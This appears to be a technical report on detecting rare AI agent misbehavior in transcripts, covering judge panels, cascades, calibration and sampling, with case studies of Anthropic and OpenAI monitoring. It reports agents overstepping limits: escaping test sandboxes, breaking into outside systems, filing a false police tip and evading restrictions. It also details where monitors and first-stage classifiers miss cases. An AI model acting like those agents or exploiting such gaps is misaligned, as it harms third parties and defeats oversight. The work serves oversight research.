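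Behavior-specific judges can raise recall only by catching bad transcripts that the general judge misses. Suppose 80 of the 100 bad transcripts show one of the ten behaviors, eight for each, and the general judge misses 40% of every kind of bad transcript. It then misses 32 of the 80. If the specific judges catch half of those 32, recall rises from 60% to 76%. If the judges' errors are independent, the specific judges also add about 4,800 false alarms, which would take about 800 hours to read. That is some 300 false alarms for each extra catch, compared with 41 for a second general judge.

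The specific judges do badly here because each one reads all 99,900 harmless transcripts but can add at most about three catches. To match the second general judge's 41 false alarms per catch, each would need a false positive rate of about 0.07%. The ratio is worse for rarer behaviors. If only one transcript contained the behavior, a judge with a 0.5% false positive rate would add about 2,500 false alarms per expected catch, which is hard to justify unless the behavior is very serious.

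Running each judge only on transcripts where the behavior it looks for is possible would reduce false alarms. For example, a judge for cheating on tests can skip every run that had no tests. If only a fifth of the transcripts have tests, and false alarms are spread evenly, this removes four-fifths of that judge's false alarms without losing any cheating it would have caught.

The developer can also set stricter thresholds, though this lowers recall somewhat. To keep the ten judges' combined false positive rate at 1%, each judge's rate must stay at about 0.1%. To be 95% confident that a judge's rate is below 0.1%, the developer would have to run it on about 3,000 harmless transcripts and see no false alarms, though the same 3,000 could be used for all ten judges. Testing on 40 harmless transcripts, as many as in Bloom's whole hand-scored set, would be far too few, because even a judge with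 a 1% false positive rate would have a two-in-three chance of raising no false alarms.

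## How can a cheap first screen raise recall when it can only discard transcripts?

A first-pass screen raises recall by saving money, which lets a better judge cover many more transcripts than the developer could otherwise afford. The cascade catches a bad transcript only if the screen passes it on and the second-stage judge then flags it, so

cascade recall = screen's recall × second-stage judge's recall on the bad transcripts it receives.

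If the second-stage judge's threshold stays fixed, the same judge reading the whole corpus would catch every bad transcript the cascade catches, so adding the screen can only lower that judge's recall or leave it unchanged. But having a strong judge read the whole corpus is often too expensive.

### What the saving buys

Suppose the developer in the running example has a strong judge with 80% recall and a screen that costs one-hundredth as much per transcript. The screen passes 95 of the 100 bad transcripts and 10% of the harmless ones. If running the strong judge on one transcript costs one unit, screening the whole corpus costs 1,000 units, and running the strong judge on the 10,085 transcripts that pass costs another 10,085.

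| Scheme | Strong judge reads | Cost | Bad transcripts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong judge, whole corpus | 100,000 | 100,000 | 80 |
| Strong judge, random sample | 11,085 | 11,085 | about 9 |
| Cascade | 10,085 | 11,085 | 75 to 80 |

On the same budget as the cascade, the strong judge alone could read only 11% of the corpus. A random sample of that size would contain about 11 bad transcripts, and the judge would catch 9 of them. The cascade catches at least 75, because the screen discards only five bad transcripts.

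In general, let *b* be the base rate, *r*₁ the screen's recall, *s* the share of harmless transcripts it passes, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ the two judges' costs per transcript. Then

average cost per transcript = *c*₁ + (*br*₁ + (1 − *b*)*s*) × *c*₂.

When misbehavior is rare, nearly all of the strong judge's work is on harmless transcripts, so the share of that work a first screen saves barely depends on the base rate. *StepShield* (2026) put a free rule-based screen in front of a language-model judge of agents' actions. The screen settled 74.2% of steps without the judge, and raising the rate of rogue behavior from 1% to 20% increased the share sent to the judge only from 25.1% to 26.9%.

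The strong judge accounts for about nine-tenths of the cascade's cost in the example. If the screen passed 5% of harmless transcripts instead of 10%, the total cost would fall by 45%, while making the screen free would reduce it by only 9%.

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives a simple test for whether a stage saves money. The share of cases it settles must exceed its cost as a fraction of the next stage's cost. The screen above passes, since it settles 90% of transcripts at 1% of the next stage's cost. But the test can be wrong when there are more than two stages. Suppose three judges cost 1, 2 and 100 units per transcript. The cheapest settles 10% of transcripts, the middle one settles another 80%, and the most expensive one reads the rest. The cheapest judge fails the test because it settles only 10% of transcripts but costs half as much as the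 middle one. Yet if the middle judge would have sent that 10% on to the expensive one, removing the cheapest judge raises the average cost per transcript from 12.8 units to 22.

Setting up a cascade also costs money. Much of the recent work on this comes from database research on semantic filters, which use a language model to pick out documents that meet a condition written in plain language, such as court opinions that reverse a lower court. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared four such systems on ten collections of documents. One system, which has an AI agent design the early stages, cost 2.9 to 12.3 times as much as having the strong model read everything. A developer who runs the same screen every week can spread that cost over many more transcripts.

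The developer can also use part of the saving to raise recall by having a second strong judge read the same 10,085 transcripts and applying the any-objection rule to the pair. This raises the total cost to about 21,200 units. Assuming the screen's misses are unrelated to the strong judges' misses, the cascade then catches about 91 bad transcripts if the two judges' misses are independent, or about 85 if their miss correlation is 0.39. One strong judge reading every transcript would catch 80, at about five times the cost.

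Adding more screens in sequence lowers recall, because their recalls multiply. The same is true of the cascades that Viola and Jones made popular in computer vision in 2001, where ten stages that each keep 99% of the targets they receive keep only about 90% overall.

A cascade can allow more loss at some stages than at others. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) tested cascades that stop an AI agent's run early when the run looks bound to fail. It set a target for overall recall and searched for the best way to divide the permitted loss among the stages. This saved more computation than the best single stage in all 24 configurations, while dividing the loss equally saved almost nothing.

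### Why overlap helps a cascade

Overlap between judges lowers the recall of an any-objection panel, but it raises the recall of a cascade. A cascade catches only the bad transcripts that both judges would flag, while a panel also catches those that only one would flag. For any two judges,

cascade recall + panel recall = *r*₁ + *r*₂,

so each catch that overlap takes away from the panel is one that the cascade gains.

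| Overlap between the screen and the strong judge | Caught by cascade | Caught by panel |
|---|---|---|
| Least possible | 75 | 100 |
| Independent | 76 | 99 |
| Miss correlation of 0.39 | 79 | 96 |
| Greatest possible | 80 | 95 |

The cascade column varies little because the screen misses few bad transcripts. A mediocre judge that is useful on a panel can still be a poor screen. If the 60% judge from the running example were the screen, the cascade would catch between 40 and 60 bad transcripts, or 48 if the two judges were independent.

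The overlap between the two judges' errors also affects the number of false alarms. If the strong judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, it produces 999 false alarms when it reads the whole corpus. When it reads only what the screen passes, about 100 would remain if the two judges' errors were independent, but all 999 would remain if the screen passed every harmless transcript that the strong judge wrongly flags. A developer therefore wants a screen that misses the same bad transcripts as the strong judge but wrongly flags different harmless ones. An ideal second member of a panel would instead miss different bad transcripts and wrongly flag the same harmless ones.

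Models from the same family tend to make similar errors, so a small model from the strong judge's family might make a good screen, even though it would add little to a panel. However, the two models would probably also raise similar false alarms, which would cancel some of the benefit.

Giving the screen less to read is also riskier than giving a panel member less to read, because transcripts the screen discards never reach the strong judge.

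### Anthropic's two-stage classifier experiment

The best-known test of this design for AI safety is about jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect prompts seeking information about biological weapons. The training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test set had about 4,000 dangerous questions disguised in various ways and 2,500 prompts from people who had tried to break Anthropic's earlier defenses.

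The second stage was always the same classifier, built on the largest model and called XL. The team varied the first stage, which discarded every prompt scoring below a threshold. They calculated cost as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + *f* × cost of stage 2,

where *f* is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes. This is the earlier formula with a base rate of zero.

The candidates for the first stage included smaller language models, a copy of XL with only its last layer retrained, and several probes. The best low-compute probe scored every token using XL's internal activations, smoothed the scores with a moving average and took the highest value. The formula limits how many harmless prompts each candidate can pass on to XL if the whole system is to use a tenth as much compute as XL alone.

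| First stage | Cost relative to XL | Most harmless prompts it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| Smallest separate model | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| XL with one retrained layer | 4.25% | 5.75% |
| Medium model | 9% | 1% |
| Large model | 25% | Tenfold saving impossible |

The compute figures for the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the models' architecture secret. With either as the first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth as much compute as XL alone, with no significant loss of performance. The retrained layer generally did better, but the probe was best when the whole system had to use less than 5% as much compute as XL.

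Two stages often did slightly better than XL alone. A cascade can't catch more than its second-stage judge at a fixed threshold, but the team measured recall across false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, so the second stage's threshold could change. They think the improvement came from uncorrelated errors, which let a lenient first stage remove many more of XL's false positives than of its true catches.

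In the running example, suppose lowering the strong judge's threshold raises its recall from 80% to 90% but also raises its false positive rate from 1% to 5%. If it read every transcript, it would raise 4,995 false alarms. If the screen discards at least four-fifths of the transcripts behind those false alarms, no more than 999 remain, which is the number at the original threshold, and the cascade catches 85 to 90 bad transcripts instead of 80. The screen discards nine-tenths of all harmless transcripts, but it will probably discard a smaller share of those that look suspicious to the strong judge.

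These results may not carry over to transcripts of misbehavior. The test used single prompts, not long agent runs, and its harmful examples were either synthetic or aimed at other classifiers. Nobody tried to break the two-stage system itself. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who can reliably fool the weak first stage can bypass the strong one.

The cost formula also assumes that harmful inputs are a negligible share of the total. That is reasonable at a base rate of 0.1%, but not for a test in which many agents cheat. If 30% of transcripts were bad, the screen in the example would pass 35.5% of the corpus, and the cascade would cost more than three times as much as before.

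Another disadvantage of probes for triage is that an outside evaluator with only the stored text would have to run a model over every transcript to get the activations. Probes add almost no compute when they run alongside the original model, because it computes the activations anyway.

### Later two-stage classifiers

Anthropic later had people attack a two-stage system directly. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the first stage used about one-third as much compute per input as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Those figures imply that the first stage accounted for about 77% of total compute, which matches what the team reports. The system used 5.4 times less compute than its single-stage predecessor, but a more efficient second-stage classifier alone accounted for a threefold reduction, so the cascade contributed a factor of only about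 two.

Attackers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the cascade and two in 226,000 on the single-stage system. These nearly equal rates are encouraging, but seven vulnerabilities are too few to rule out a real difference.

The final version replaced the first stage with a probe that sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and used about 40 times less compute than the single-stage system. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. In a plain cascade, this lower correlation would reduce recall somewhat. But this system averages the probe's and second-stage classifier's scores on everything the probe passes on, so it also benefits from the differences between them.

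Google DeepMind's design lets the first stage flag some cases by itself. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a probe to look for prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. The probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to a language model. This arrangement had a lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

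A cascade like this can catch more than its second-stage judge, because the first stage can flag a prompt that the judge would have passed. But in triage, the upper threshold would have to be very strict. If the screen flagged even 0.5% of harmless transcripts outright, that would add up to 500 false alarms that no stronger judge had checked.

### Setting the screen's threshold

A developer can set the score below which the screen discards transcripts by running it on transcripts known to be bad. If the threshold discards the five lowest-scoring of 100 such transcripts, recall on that sample is 95%. But the sample may not be representative, and the true recall would be below 95% about 62% of the time.

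An exact binomial test adds the necessary margin. *ACTIS* (Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues, 2026) uses one as a safeguard when tuning semantic filters. The test gives the probability that a screen with recall no better than the target would miss as few of the known positives as the tested screen did. If that probability is at most 5%, the developer can accept the threshold. With *n* positives and no misses, the condition for a target recall of *R* is *R*ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

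| Target recall for the screen | Positives needed, none missed | One missed | Two missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

With 124 positives, for example, the developer can set the threshold at the third-lowest score, so that two fall below it. This gives 95% confidence that the screen passes at least 95% of bad transcripts of the same kind. With 59 positives, the same guarantee requires setting the threshold at the lowest score, so one positive with an unusually low score could make the screen pass most of the corpus.

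A weaker guarantee needs fewer examples. *CRC-Screen* (2026), which looks for hazardous orders at companies that make DNA, uses conformal risk control, which limits the average miss rate. To keep that average to 5%, 19 positives are enough if the threshold is set at the lowest score among them. However, about one time in seven, a threshold set this way would have a true recall below 90%.

When only one transcript in 1,000 is bad, the developer would have to label about 59,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find even 59 positives. With importance sampling, the developer can label fewer by choosing high-scoring transcripts more often and giving each of them less weight in the estimate. On a set of 50,000 images of which 0.1% were positive, Marchant and colleagues had to send every image to the expensive model under uniform sampling, but only 19.6% under importance sampling. They still chose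 40% of the sample uniformly, because otherwise positives that the screen scored near zero would almost never appear in it.

Some published methods don't meet their stated guarantees. Marchant and colleagues tested LOTUS, a semantic filtering system, on 42 benchmarks with targets of 95% for both precision and recall. LOTUS was supposed to miss these targets in at most 5% of runs, but its failure rate was significantly higher than that on 90.5% of the benchmarks. Such failures typically came from testing many thresholds without correcting for multiple comparisons and from using approximations that are inaccurate when positives are rare.

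Hou and colleagues adapted LOTUS to aim for overall accuracy, which is much easier to achieve than recall when positives are rare. This explains why they seem to have found the opposite, with LOTUS meeting their 95% target in 98.2% of runs. A developer should therefore set the target on recall.

Semantic filtering methods also treat the strong model's verdict as the truth. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki, 2026) does this, and its method met a 90% accuracy target on 95% of queries. In triage, this could be dangerous. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts are bad. A strong judge with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 80 bad transcripts and 999 harmless ones. A screen that kept 95% of those flagged transcripts would discard 54, and in the worst case all 54 would be bad. The developer should therefore set the threshold on confirmed cases of misbehavior,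 even though a strong judge's flags are much easier to collect.

### Which guarantees fail when the data shift

A recall guarantee based on old examples applies only to new transcripts that resemble them. If the examples are last quarter's cheating on coding tests, the 95% in the table doesn't cover a new way of cheating or a new kind of task. Synthetic examples have the same problem. So do examples that an earlier judge found, since those are likely to be the easier ones.

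In *CRC-Screen*, the allowance for a small sample adds only about one percentage point to the miss rate when there are 100 known hazards. But when the test hazards came from a different biological family, they differed from the known hazards by 0.19 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee loosens as that difference grows, so a promised miss rate of 5% means little with a correction of that size.

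Guarantees about false positives fail too. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), a classifier was calibrated to flag at most 1% of the legitimate emails in one collection, but it flagged 2.1% of those in another. If new harmless transcripts looked more suspicious than the old ones, the screen in the running example would likewise pass on more of them, which would raise the bill. The developer would notice that increase, but a drop in recall has no visible effect.

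A screen can fail simply because a transcript is long. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple probe on short prompts, and it missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks hidden in long stretches of code, because averaging its scores over all the text diluted the signal. Another probe, also trained only on short prompts, used the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens and missed only 3% of the long attacks. Agent transcripts are often very long, so a developer should include long ones in the examples used to set the threshold.

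The tools available to an AI agent also matter. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which sets limits on risky tool calls, found that with fixed thresholds, violations increased as the data moved further from the original examples. Its formal guarantee does not cover sets of tools absent from the calibration data.

A guarantee based on a fresh random or importance-weighted sample of the corpus itself avoids this problem. *ACTIS* takes this approach, so its guarantee holds for the collection it sampled, provided the labels are right. But the guarantee doesn't cover next month's transcripts.

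Hou and colleagues suggest watching for changes in the screen's scores, which requires no extra scoring because the screen already scores every item. This could reveal a broad change, such as a new type of task, but 100 bad transcripts among 100,000 are too few to change the score distribution noticeably. They also may not get unusual scores. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that low-compute classifiers confidently labeled new kinds of jailbreak as harmless, so its cascade never passed them to the stronger model.

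## What have staged scans of real transcripts found and missed?

In 2026 Anthropic searched its stored transcripts several times for cases where a model had acted on real computer systems. The searches found serious incidents that nobody had noticed for months. But the first search missed one because it didn't cover that transcript, so a better judge wouldn't have caught it.

### The July search

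On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to begin checking its own cybersecurity tests two days later for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company found possible cases on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents. The two affected organizations it managed to reach had not detected anything.

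The search covered 141,006 runs and found six bad runs, or about one in 23,500. That base rate is less than a twentieth of the running example's. A judge with a 1% false positive rate would also have flagged about 1,400 harmless runs, so even with perfect recall, fewer than one flag in 200 would have been correct. Nobody could check that many in a day, since each of the bad runs contained 10 to 34 hours of model work. Anthropic's search must have been far more selective than such a judge, or people must have started with the most alarming results.

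Anthropic used what it calls an agentic search because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. In such a search, a model typically decides what to look for and which records to open, instead of applying one prompt to every transcript. This can find a blatant incident fast, but it is hard to know afterward which transcripts the model read properly.

In August, Anthropic came across a set of runs with internet access that the July search had missed while it was gathering transcripts for METR. METR is an independent organization that evaluates AI systems and had agreed to investigate the incidents. One of these runs was from the January incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after failing to abort its task.

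Measured against all four incidents, the July search had a recall of 75% over incidents and 86% over runs. Neither figure describes how well it read the transcripts it covered, where no later search has turned up another incident as serious. For any search,

overall recall = share of bad transcripts covered × recall on those transcripts.

The July search lost recall through the first factor. Ten more judges on the same 141,006 runs would still have missed the January incident.

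The office of US Rep. Casar asked Anthropic in a follow-up letter which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could confirm that there were no other incidents. The question about coverage was a good one, because readers can't tell from the total whether it includes runs from January.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects more broadly in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic argues its automated monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models, yet it noticed none of these incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. The objection is fair, but Mowshowitz overstates the scale by writing that Claude had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Anthropic said only that Claude could have obtained access in those runs.

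### The scan of 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These transcripts included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as logs from training environments, from subagents (models that another agent starts to do part of its work) and from many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity.

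This time Anthropic used a cascade. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total, to Claude for review. If each review cost ten cents, reviewing these transcripts would have cost $920,000, compared with $48 million for the full set.

The first stage looked for something this kind of misbehavior requires, rather than for the misbehavior itself, since a model can't break into a real company's server without contacting it. A screen like that can be crude and still have high recall, because it doesn't have to decide whether an action was harmful. The stated reasoning that misled one of Anthropic's monitors about the Mythos 5 incident wouldn't affect a search for IP addresses.

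Bad transcripts were still very rare after this screen. The seven known runs were about one in 69 million of all the transcripts and one in 1.3 million of those Claude reviewed. If Claude had wrongly flagged 1% of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had 92,000 false alarms to read, which would take one person nearly eight working years at ten minutes each. Keeping false alarms below 1,000 would require a false positive rate of about 0.01%. It is unclear how many transcripts Claude flagged, or how many of those a person read.

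The scan again found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, and no other case of similar or worse severity. This doesn't rule out other misbehavior. The first stage would have discarded a run in which a model cheated on a test without going online, and a milder action on a real website could have passed both stages without being severe enough to count.

### Cases that no judge had read

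Anthropic's September assessment also left out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute had found in its own tests. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access deliberately enabled. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

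That is 21% of the runs, roughly 5,000 times the rate in the July search. At that rate, nobody needs a cascade, because someone who read ten of the 43 runs at random would have a 93% chance of seeing at least one bad run. The institute also found the problem quickly. It ran the challenge 122 times on several models between July 25 and 28, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's assessment of the dangers of its models. The institute published its findings on August 4, ten days after the first run. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its own report later that month.

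In the Risk Report, Anthropic also disclosed a much longer gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who provide human feedback on Claude had about 133 million exchanges with it while the classifiers that block help with biological weapons were off. The same setting also disabled the log of the classifiers' flags, so no flagged conversation could reach a reviewer. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check the retained transcripts. Sonnet flagged 62 that did not come from deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

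For eleven months, an absence of flags from this traffic looked the same as an absence of misuse. A count of the conversations the classifiers had read would have distinguished the two. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as saying the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Misuse can also be spread over several conversations that each look harmless alone. Anthropic caught several attacks on its customers' systems only by looking across many requests over time. Partly for this reason, it plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. A judge that reads one transcript at a time would have little chance of catching such an attack, even if it had high recall on single transcripts.

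### The October report on milder actions

By October Anthropic was looking for less severe behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four types of action:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
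- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the summer's incidents, and thinks their real-world impact was minimal.

Most of them came from the transcript review that began in July, according to Park (2026), who summarized the report in Korean for the PyTorchKR forum. Anthropic first checked cybersecurity evaluations that should have been offline, then evaluations with deliberate internet access. It found nothing else as serious as the summer's incidents and then widened the search to milder cases in which a model had used a real website or system in an unintended way. In October it was still reviewing lower-risk transcripts, records of internal use and training environments with internet access.

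Most of the cases came from evaluations in which the model searches the live web for hard-to-find information. A screen for web addresses is useless there because every harmless run contains them. A judge therefore has to read every run and distinguish ordinary searches from runs like the one in which Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in a university's server to run a calculation.

One advantage of these evaluations for finding rare behavior is that Anthropic runs each task hundreds or thousands of times. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000 on average, 1,000 runs have a 63% chance of containing at least one bad transcript. A judge with 60% recall that reads them all has about a 45% chance of catching at least one.

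Detection was often slow. In one of the October cases, a Claude model submitted a made-up tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) dates the tip to July, and CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) that Anthropic notified the police on October 7. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

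| Case | When it happened | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three incidents | April 2026 at the earliest | July transcript search | Up to nearly four months |
| Opus 4.6 incident | January 2026 | Gathering transcripts for METR | Six to eight months |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | July 25–28, 2026 | The institute's own findings | At most ten days, to publication |
| False police tip | July 2026 | Probably the transcript review | 10 to 14 weeks, to notifying the police |

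Judges are fast. Mohammadi's step-checking judge took about ten seconds per transcript, and even a very long run shouldn't take a judge more than a few hours. Most of the delay in the first two rows came before anyone ran a judge on the right transcripts.

Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors evaluations as they run, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

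### How much traffic Anthropic's routine monitoring reads

Before the July incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. It also sampled its internal traffic. The Risk Report describes two offline monitors. One is based on Claude Opus 4.6 and reads only the model's response. The other is based on Claude Opus 4.8 and also reads the prompt. The table uses the blogger's summary of the monitors' coverage. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps.

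| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | Opus 4.6 | All |
| Responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding scaffolds | Opus 4.8 | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Opus 4.8 | 0.02%, inconsistently |

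A second stage filters out false positives and passes about 50 transcripts a week to researchers. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about eight hours. The Risk Report covers events up to mid-July. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models.

Human reviewers at the last stage can also lower recall. In a separate review of its training environments, Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training too long. The recall of the whole process is therefore the share of bad transcripts sampled, multiplied by the recall of the monitor, the second stage and the human reviewer.

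### How sampling limits recall

Suppose the developer in the running example has a judge read a random sample of the 100,000 transcripts. On average, the sample contains the same share of the 100 bad transcripts as of all transcripts, and the judge can't catch the bad ones outside it. The table applies Anthropic's sampling rates to this example. For a behavior that keeps recurring, the last column gives the number of bad transcripts needed for a 95% chance that one judge catches at least one of them.

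| Share sampled | Bad transcripts read | Caught by one judge | Caught by two independent judges | Bad transcripts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 60 | 84 | 4 |
| 25% | 25 | 15 | 21 | 19 |
| 5% | 5 | 3 | 4.2 | 99 |
| 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.17 | about 2,500 |
| 0.02% | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.017 | about 25,000 |

At a 0.2% sampling rate, even a perfect judge would see, on average, only one in 500 one-off incidents. Adding a second judge raises the expected catches from 0.12 to 0.17, while doubling the sample raises them to 0.24 with the same number of judge readings. The larger sample also produces fewer false alarms per catch, because a first judge finds bad transcripts more easily than a second judge finds the ones the first missed. A developer who samples at random should therefore enlarge the sample before adding a second judge.

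Anthropic samples some of its traffic at higher rates than the rest, which helps a great deal if the misbehavior occurs in the traffic it samples most. Suppose 70 of the 100 bad transcripts fall in the traffic sampled at 25% and the other 30 in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. The monitor would then read about 17.6 of the bad transcripts, nearly all of them from the first group.

Long incidents are also easier to catch if the monitor samples individual responses instead of whole transcripts, as the descriptions in Anthropic's table suggest it does. If an agent makes ten impactful tool calls and each is sampled independently at 25%, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one. Even at 0.2%, it has a 41% chance of reading at least one call in a run of 264, the median number of commands in the collection by Li and colleagues. A prompt normally contains the earlier part of the conversation,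 so a monitor that reads it can also find a bad action several steps back. This overlap probably explains why about half of all tokens from agent scaffolds reach the Opus 4.8 monitor at some point, although it samples only a quarter of the impactful calls.

The blogger claims that all the incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. That is doubtful, because the rating rose mainly due to the UK AI Security Institute's tests, while the sampling rates are for Anthropic's internal traffic.

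Sampling is much better for estimating how common a behavior is than for catching every instance. Offline monitors found Claude Mythos Preview circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and transferring data without authorization in fewer than 0.0002%, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on the model. At the second rate, or one response in 500,000, a 0.2% sample of 250 million responses would contain about one case. The true rates could be higher, since the monitors may have missed some cases.

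### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitors 99.9% of what its internal coding agents do, using GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most capable model. The monitor reads the full conversation, including tool calls and reasoning, and serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes. Several other monitors, some based on older models, also read each transcript. This makes the system a panel, though it is unclear whether a flag from one monitor is enough to raise an alert.

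The monitoring has caught agents calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. In one case, after an automated process had asked a model for the time hundreds of times, the model began replying with instructions to delete files, apparently addressed to whatever was asking. As of March, OpenAI had found no sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance. The monitor had also flagged everything that employees reported independently, but this is a fairly easy test because employees are most likely to notice blatant cases.

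The roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts mentioned earlier came from tens of millions of runs. If there were 20 million runs, that is one alert in 20,000. Even if every alert was wrong, the false positive rate at that severity would be 0.005%, compared with 1% for the judge in the running example. Over five months, the alerts averaged about 46 a week, close to the 50 or so transcripts that Anthropic's researchers read. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, since OpenAI's covers a single level of severity.

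An alert rate that low probably requires a strict threshold, which lowers recall somewhat. But wide coverage can make up for a lot of missed cases. In the running example, a judge with 60% recall that reads a quarter of the transcripts catches 15 bad ones. A stricter judge that reads all of them needs only 15% recall to catch as many.

OpenAI's 99.9% figure applies only to internal coding. The escape that led to Anthropic's July search happened during a cybersecurity evaluation.

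## Which scheme finds the most for a fixed amount of human review?

Adding a judge raises both recall and false positives, but so does lowering a single judge's threshold. A fair test therefore compares a panel with one judge whose threshold is low enough to produce as many false positives. Security researchers face the same problem when they evaluate software that sorts alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports missed attacks alongside the share of alerts sent to analysts, because a system can miss fewer attacks by sending analysts more alerts.

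### A pair of judges or a lower threshold

In the running example, two judges whose misses and false alarms each have a correlation of 0.39 catch about 75 bad transcripts, with 1,600 false positives. How many one judge would catch at the same false positive rate depends on how its scores are distributed. A common assumption is that scores are normally distributed for both harmless and bad transcripts, with the same spread but a higher average for the bad ones.

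With a 1% false positive rate, the judge's threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. With 60% recall, it is 0.25 below the bad average, so the two averages are 2.58 apart. Raising the false positive rate to 1.6% means lowering the threshold to 2.14, which gives

recall = Φ(2.58 − 2.14) = Φ(0.44) ≈ 67%,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its average.

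The pair catches about eight more than this, so a lower threshold could have provided only about half of its 15-point gain. Lowering the threshold adds about 88 false positives per extra catch, compared with 41 for adding the second judge. To catch 75 on its own, the first judge would produce about 2,750 false positives.

The single judge's catch of 67 depends on the scores of bad and harmless transcripts being equally spread out. If the bad transcripts' scores were twice as spread out as the harmless ones', it would catch 63, and if they were half as spread out, it would catch 73. Bad transcripts range from blatant to barely detectable, so their scores probably vary more, which favors the pair.

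If the false-alarm correlation stays at 0.39, the pair loses its advantage once the miss correlation reaches about 0.71. If false alarms are independent, it loses its advantage at about 0.58. If the two correlations are equal, the pair keeps a slight advantage until the judges are identical, because its false positives decrease along with its extra catches.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison with real classifiers in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained models to recognize unsafe conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of misbehavior left out of the training data, such as scheming and lying about failed tool calls. They set every threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

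| Monitor | Average recall |
|---|---|
| One classifier | 38.8% |
| Highest score from five similar classifiers | 37.1% |
| One classifier plus a detector of unfamiliar conversations | 44.8% |

Flagging a transcript when the highest of five classifiers' scores passes a threshold is the same as applying the any-objection rule with one threshold for all five. Their scores were highly correlated, so once the threshold was high enough to hold false positives at 1%, the panel did slightly worse than a single classifier.

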